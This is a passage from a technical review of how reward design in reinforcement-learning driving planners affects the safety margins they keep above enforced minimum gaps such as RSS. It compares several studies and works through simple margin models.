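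An early example took its target from human drivers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, measured headways in 1,341 stretches of car-following on a busy motorway near San Francisco. They fitted a lognormal curve, which rises steeply to a peak and then tails off slowly, and made its height at the current headway h part of the reward:

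f(h) = exp(−(ln h − 0.4226)² / (2 × 0.4365²)) / (0.4365 × h × √(2π))

This is about 0.07 at a headway of 0.5 s, 0.57 at 1 s and 0.38 at 2 s, and peaks at 0.66 near 1.3 s. Two other terms penalise jerk and a time to collision below 7 s.

The trained planner kept its headway between 1 and 2 s throughout, while the human drivers ranged from 0 to 6 s. These figures come from a histogram of every time step, which none of the experiments with an enforced minimum provided. The planner's average reward was about 0.64, which it could only reach by staying close to the reward's peak most of the time. Its TTC fell below 5 s in 8% of the drives, compared with 35% for the humans.

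(The study's headways include the length of the car in front, so 1.3 s at 10 m/s behind a 5 m car leaves only 8 m of empty road.)

One target can't show that the target sets the gap, because the planner might have settled near 1.3 s anyway. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained planners with three different targets. Up to and slightly beyond its peak, their reward for a gap g is

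exp(−½ × ((g − g_opt) / (½ g_opt))²), with g_opt = vT + 2 m

where v is the car's speed and T is the target in seconds. At 15 m/s with T = 1.5 s, the reward peaks at 24.5 m and falls to 0.61 at half that distance. On the far side it declines slowly, reaching zero only at 229 m, so a car that is far behind has little reason to rush forward.

Hart and colleagues set T, the target time gap in the reward, to 1, 1.5 and 2 s, and had each planner follow a leader whose speed came from a recorded drive in Naples. Each planner roughly kept its own target gap whenever it was moving. At 15 m/s, the three targets are 17, 24.5 and 32 m. This is the most direct evidence that the reward sets the gap, although no override layer enforced a minimum in these tests.

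A headway target doesn't always leave a margin above the minimum, though. At a steady 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s gives a gap of 47 m, which is 24 m more than the shorter of the two motorway minimums. If the leader is travelling at only 20 m/s, the RSS minimum rises to 65 m while the target stays at 47 m. The reward then favours a gap that the envelope forbids, and only the override layer stops the car from closing to it. With the parameters that require 83 m, the target is too short even when both cars travel at 30 m/s.

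Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, use one planner for both following and changing lanes. Its reward for following is −(v* − v)², where v* is the speed that suits the current distance:

v* = (distance − 10 m) / 2 s

The formula applies until v* reaches the car's free-flow speed. Behind a leader at a steady 6 m/s, the best distance is 22 m. At 18 m, v* is 4 m/s and the reward is −4 before weighting. A separate collision penalty applies only when another vehicle is closer than 14 m, so without the car-following term, 18 m would be as good as 22 m. In the tests, the car settled at a constant distance behind its new leader after changing lanes and had no collisions in 100 runs of each of four scenarios.

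The reward has no such target for the car behind. When the planner changes lanes, only the collision penalty covers the vehicle it moves in front of. That penalty is zero beyond 14 m, so it doesn't favor 30 m of clearance over 15 m. In the tests, the car made this kind of lane change, starting alongside another vehicle in the target lane and accelerating to move in ahead of it. The reward therefore encourages extra room behind the car much less than extra room in front.

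The study's safety measure, the inverse of time to collision, doesn't establish how much room the car left. Its highest value was 0.054 to 0.107 per second, compared with 0.214 for a rule-based driver. But the measure counts lengthways closing speed only for vehicles less than 14 m away in that direction and at least 2.8 m to the side, so it ignores how fast the car closes on a vehicle ahead in the same lane.

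### Paying for room after the test is passed

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, keep a benchmark's pass/fail tests but add a graded score that also credits extra room. Their planner is a vision-language model that plans four seconds of driving from a camera image and the car's recent motion. For each plan, the reward is

R = 2F + (1 − ηF) × S + 0.25 × F × P

F is 1 if the plan causes no collision, stays on the road and passes the TTC test, and 0 otherwise. P measures progress from 0 to 1. S is a safety score from 0 to 1 that rises with the plan's smallest clearance from obstacles, smallest TTC margin and smallest distance from the edge of the road. If the plan breaks a limit, S is higher the later it does so.

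The factor η reduces the weight of the safety score S once a plan has passed the safety tests. Sun and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a safe plan earns a reward of 2 + 0.5S + 0.25P, where P is the progress score, while an unsafe plan earns only S. An unsafe plan earns at most 1 and a safe plan at least 2, so progress can't make up for failing a test. Among safe plans, an increase in S adds twice as much reward as an equal increase in P. With η = 1, the rewards of safe plans would differ only by progress.

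That would matter a great deal for the training algorithm, GRPO, because it compares several plans for the same scene and makes the better ones more likely. If every plan passes and the reward ignores extra room, GRPO can only favour the plans that make more progress.

Sun and colleagues compared their reward with the plain benchmark score, starting from the same model:

| Reward used in RL | Progress | No at-fault collision | TTC test passed |
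|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 82.0 | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Benchmark score | 87.2 | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Layered reward | 87.2 | 98.7% | 95.9% |

Training on the benchmark score raised progress but reduced safety somewhat, while the layered reward achieved the same progress without reducing safety. This would be expected if the graded score counteracts the incentive to give up safety for progress. But the two rewards differ in several ways, including the large bonus for passing every test, and the study doesn't test η separately. It also reports no clearances, so it is unclear by how much the planner passed the TTC test.

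In a second, less encouraging comparison, Sun and colleagues skipped the step they normally take before RL, which is to train the model on corrected versions of its own failed plans. With the same layered reward, progress rose from 81.1 to 88.8, but the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 98.6% to 97.8%, and the TTC pass rate fell from 95.4% to 94.1%. Without the earlier training, the graded score evidently didn't outweigh the incentive to make progress.

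### An incentive that fades inside the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to a budget for total cost. Their method, IP3O, continues with a small incentive once the policy is within budget. If x is the expected cost minus the budget, the penalty is

x, when x is zero or more
α × (exp(x/α) − 1), when x is below zero

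The algorithm multiplies this penalty by a weight w and subtracts the result from the reward, so a negative penalty becomes a bonus. Before weighting, the bonus levels off at α. With α = 0.5, a policy one unit under budget earns 0.43, and a policy two units under earns 0.49. Hazra and colleagues chose this shape because a bonus that kept growing could make a robot so cautious that it never reached its goal.

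They also state a theorem that a large enough w leaves the best policy the same as in the original problem, which would usually put it right at the limit. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose each extra unit of cost earns a reward of λ. Just under the budget, cutting the cost slightly loses reward at a rate of λ and gains bonus at a rate of w × exp(x/α). The two balance at

x = −α × ln(w/λ)

If w is larger than λ, the best policy therefore stays below the budget. (The proof assumes that w times the penalty is at least λx, which is false just below the budget when w exceeds λ.) With α = 0.5, the unused budget is 0.35 units when w is twice λ and 1.15 units when w is ten times λ. IP3O can create a margin, but it is small compared with the budget of 25 used in most of the experiments. A much heavier penalty adds little to the margin, as in the earlier model of noisy gaps.

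In the experiments, two simulated robots rewarded for running fast earned more with α = 0.1 but often exceeded their budget for speeding. With α = 0.5 they mostly kept to it, and higher values made little further difference. For the only driving test, in the MetaDrive simulator, the paper reports the cars' combined reward but not the gaps they kept.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

All these rewards require a designer to decide how much room is worth having. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) draws on data from human drivers instead. Its planners learn by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for speed, but discounting still favours an early arrival.

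Planners trained on this reward alone drove fast, swerved around other vehicles and squeezed through narrow gaps. They finished their trips in an average of 38 steps, or 3.8 s.

Cornelisse and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. During self-play, they penalised the planner for giving a low probability to actions that were likely under this network. Unlike a collision penalty, this penalty applies even when no crash is near, so the planner loses reward for closing a gap that a human would leave open.

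The planners were tested in 10,000 new scenes, with the other road users replaying recorded human movements. With the human data, the planner had at-fault collisions in 0.7% of scenes instead of 2.1%, but it left the road in 1.4% instead of 0.6%. The share of trips it completed without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed, at 96.8% against 96.7%.

The collisions also became less severe. The planner in this comparison had an at-fault rate of 0.6%, the same as the planner trained with three hours of human data. About one of its collisions (2.0%) changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with about fifty (23.3%) without human data.

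Cornelisse and colleagues conclude from videos that the planners trained with human data follow at greater distances, avoid cutting in and give way more. They don't measure these gaps, but their other figures are consistent with this. Trips took 64 steps instead of 38, and the car's average distance along the road from the human driver's position at the same moment fell from 13.3 to 5.6 m.

These experiments are good evidence that rewarding early arrival leads a planner to leave small gaps, and that human data reduces this effect. Because none of them enforced a safety envelope, they can't show where one would have stopped the car. Imitating people isn't enough to make a planner safe. A planner trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving scored higher for realism than the self-play planners, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

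### Human-like decisions inside RSS

Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, researchers in Karlsruhe, combine human data with RSS in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*. They extend the RSS rules to junctions where the car must give way. The car must be able either to stop before the area where the paths cross or to get through it safely.

Within these rules, the planner can approach fast, brake steadily or slow down early. It simulates 500 possible futures for each option and scores them for progress, comfort, risk and politeness, using weights learned from recorded human drivers. Human driving couldn't replace the safety envelope, because people broke the RSS rules in 17.1% of 11,081 recorded crossings.

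Wang and colleagues count how often the car has to fall back on hard braking, using at least 80% of its maximum, to avoid breaking the rules. They compare the learned planner with two hand-written ones under the same envelope, one that always approaches fast and one that always brakes steadily:

| Setting | Fast approach | Learned | Steady braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a fairly clear view | 17.1% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
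| Junction with a badly blocked view | 30.3% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Roundabouts | 24.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

The learned planner had far fewer of these close calls than the fast one, and its average speed was only 2% to 3% lower. This is direct evidence that, under RSS, how often a car comes close to breaking the rules depends heavily on how its planner chooses among the actions they allow. But the fast planner is hand-written, so the comparison doesn't show that training for progress produces close calls. Hard braking is also only an indirect measure of the gaps a car keeps.

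In *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang (2024) applies the method to motorways. In 1,000 simulated merges into dense traffic, a rule-based planner had to fall back 181 times, typically by stopping hard at the end of the merging lane. The learned planner had to fall back 22 times and merged faster, in 6.2 s on average instead of 8.1 s. In one example, the rule-based car kept trying for the same gap until it ran out of road, while the learned planner switched to the gap behind. Its advantage may therefore come from choosing better gaps rather than from leaving more room.

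Wang also trained one version on the more aggressive human drivers and another on the more defensive ones. The aggressive version had 23 fall-backs and the defensive version had 19, so changing the weights had the expected effect, but a small one. Making the planner reject any option with an estimated fall-back risk above 20% had a larger effect. Fall-backs halved from 22 to 11, and merging took 0.4 s longer.

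### Does a larger buffer only move the limit?

The success of the cap suggests that adding a buffer to the enforced minimum would be a much simpler remedy than a new reward. One objection is that a planner that settles at 23 m will settle at 30 m if the limit is raised to 30 m, again leaving no margin.

The objection applies to the planner but not to the car, which still needs the same distance to stop. In the motorway example, the extra 7 m would cover an error of 1 m/s in the leader's speed, but not a response time of 0.8 s or braking limited to 5 m/s². A 17 m buffer would cover any one of these errors.

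However, the same buffer can't cover two errors at once. Suppose engineers add 7 m to allow for worn brakes, and a later team relies on the same 7 m to allow for a slow network. If both problems occur together, a planner that keeps only the minimum distance won't have enough room, though one that usually stays further back might.

A buffer also doesn't reproduce the variation in human driving, even when it is based on human behaviour. RSS allows a crossing car to clear the junction just as the other vehicle arrives. Wang and colleagues require an extra 0.5 s because 81.4% of drivers in 4,057 recorded crossings left more than that. A planner that always left exactly 0.5 s would satisfy this rule but leave less time than four in five of those drivers.

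A fixed buffer is enough when engineers know how large the errors can be, the errors are similar everywhere, and the extra room has little downside. For example, a 5 m buffer works against a 0.1 s delay in the car's computer, however strongly the planner is rewarded for making progress.

A graded reward does more when the value of room changes from one moment to the next. Suppose each metre of margin m costs the planner c in lost progress, as in the earlier model, but margin also earns a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − exp(−m/10)). The first metres earn the most and later ones earn less and less. The best margin is

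m = 10 × ln(0.05/c)

or zero if c is 0.05 or more. With invented values of c, it compares with a fixed buffer as follows:

| Progress lost per metre, c | Best margin with the bonus | Margin with a 10 m buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 m | 10 m |
| 0.01 | 16 m | 10 m |
| 0.02 | 9 m | 10 m |
| 0.05 | 0 m | 10 m |

On an open road, where keeping a few extra metres barely affects progress, the planner keeps 23 m. When its merging lane is about to end and waiting would cause a serious delay, it accepts 9 m. A fixed buffer requires 10 m in both cases, which gives up easily gained safety in the first and might block the merge in the second. But the last row shows that if the designers value progress too highly, a planner relying on the reward alone loses its whole margin, whereas a fixed buffer remains. The two work well together, with the buffer covering errors that engineers can measure and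 a graded reward encouraging the planner to keep room beyond it.

The shape of the bonus also matters. If each metre of room earned the same bonus, the planner would take either as much room as it could get or none. If this bonus also stopped growing at an upper bound, as the clearance score in RefineDrive does, a planner that gained more from room than from progress would settle at that bound. The objection would then be partly right, because the bonus would have created a second limit.

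Experimenters could tell these rewards apart by raising the enforced minimum gap from 23 to 30 m and retraining the planners. A planner rewarded only for progress should increase its gap from 23 to 30 m. One with a 40 m target should stay at 40 m, so its margin above the minimum would shrink from 17 to 10 m. One with the bonus above and c = 0.01 should increase its gap from 39 to 46 m, keeping its 16 m margin. Because the first and third planners would both increase their gaps by 7 m, the experimenters would need to record the size of the margin as well as whether the gap changes.

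Hazra and colleagues ran the closest existing test, in which they varied the cost budget for two simulated robots. The robots kept within a range of budgets while still earning reward, but the budgets limited total cost, not the distance the robots kept from anything.
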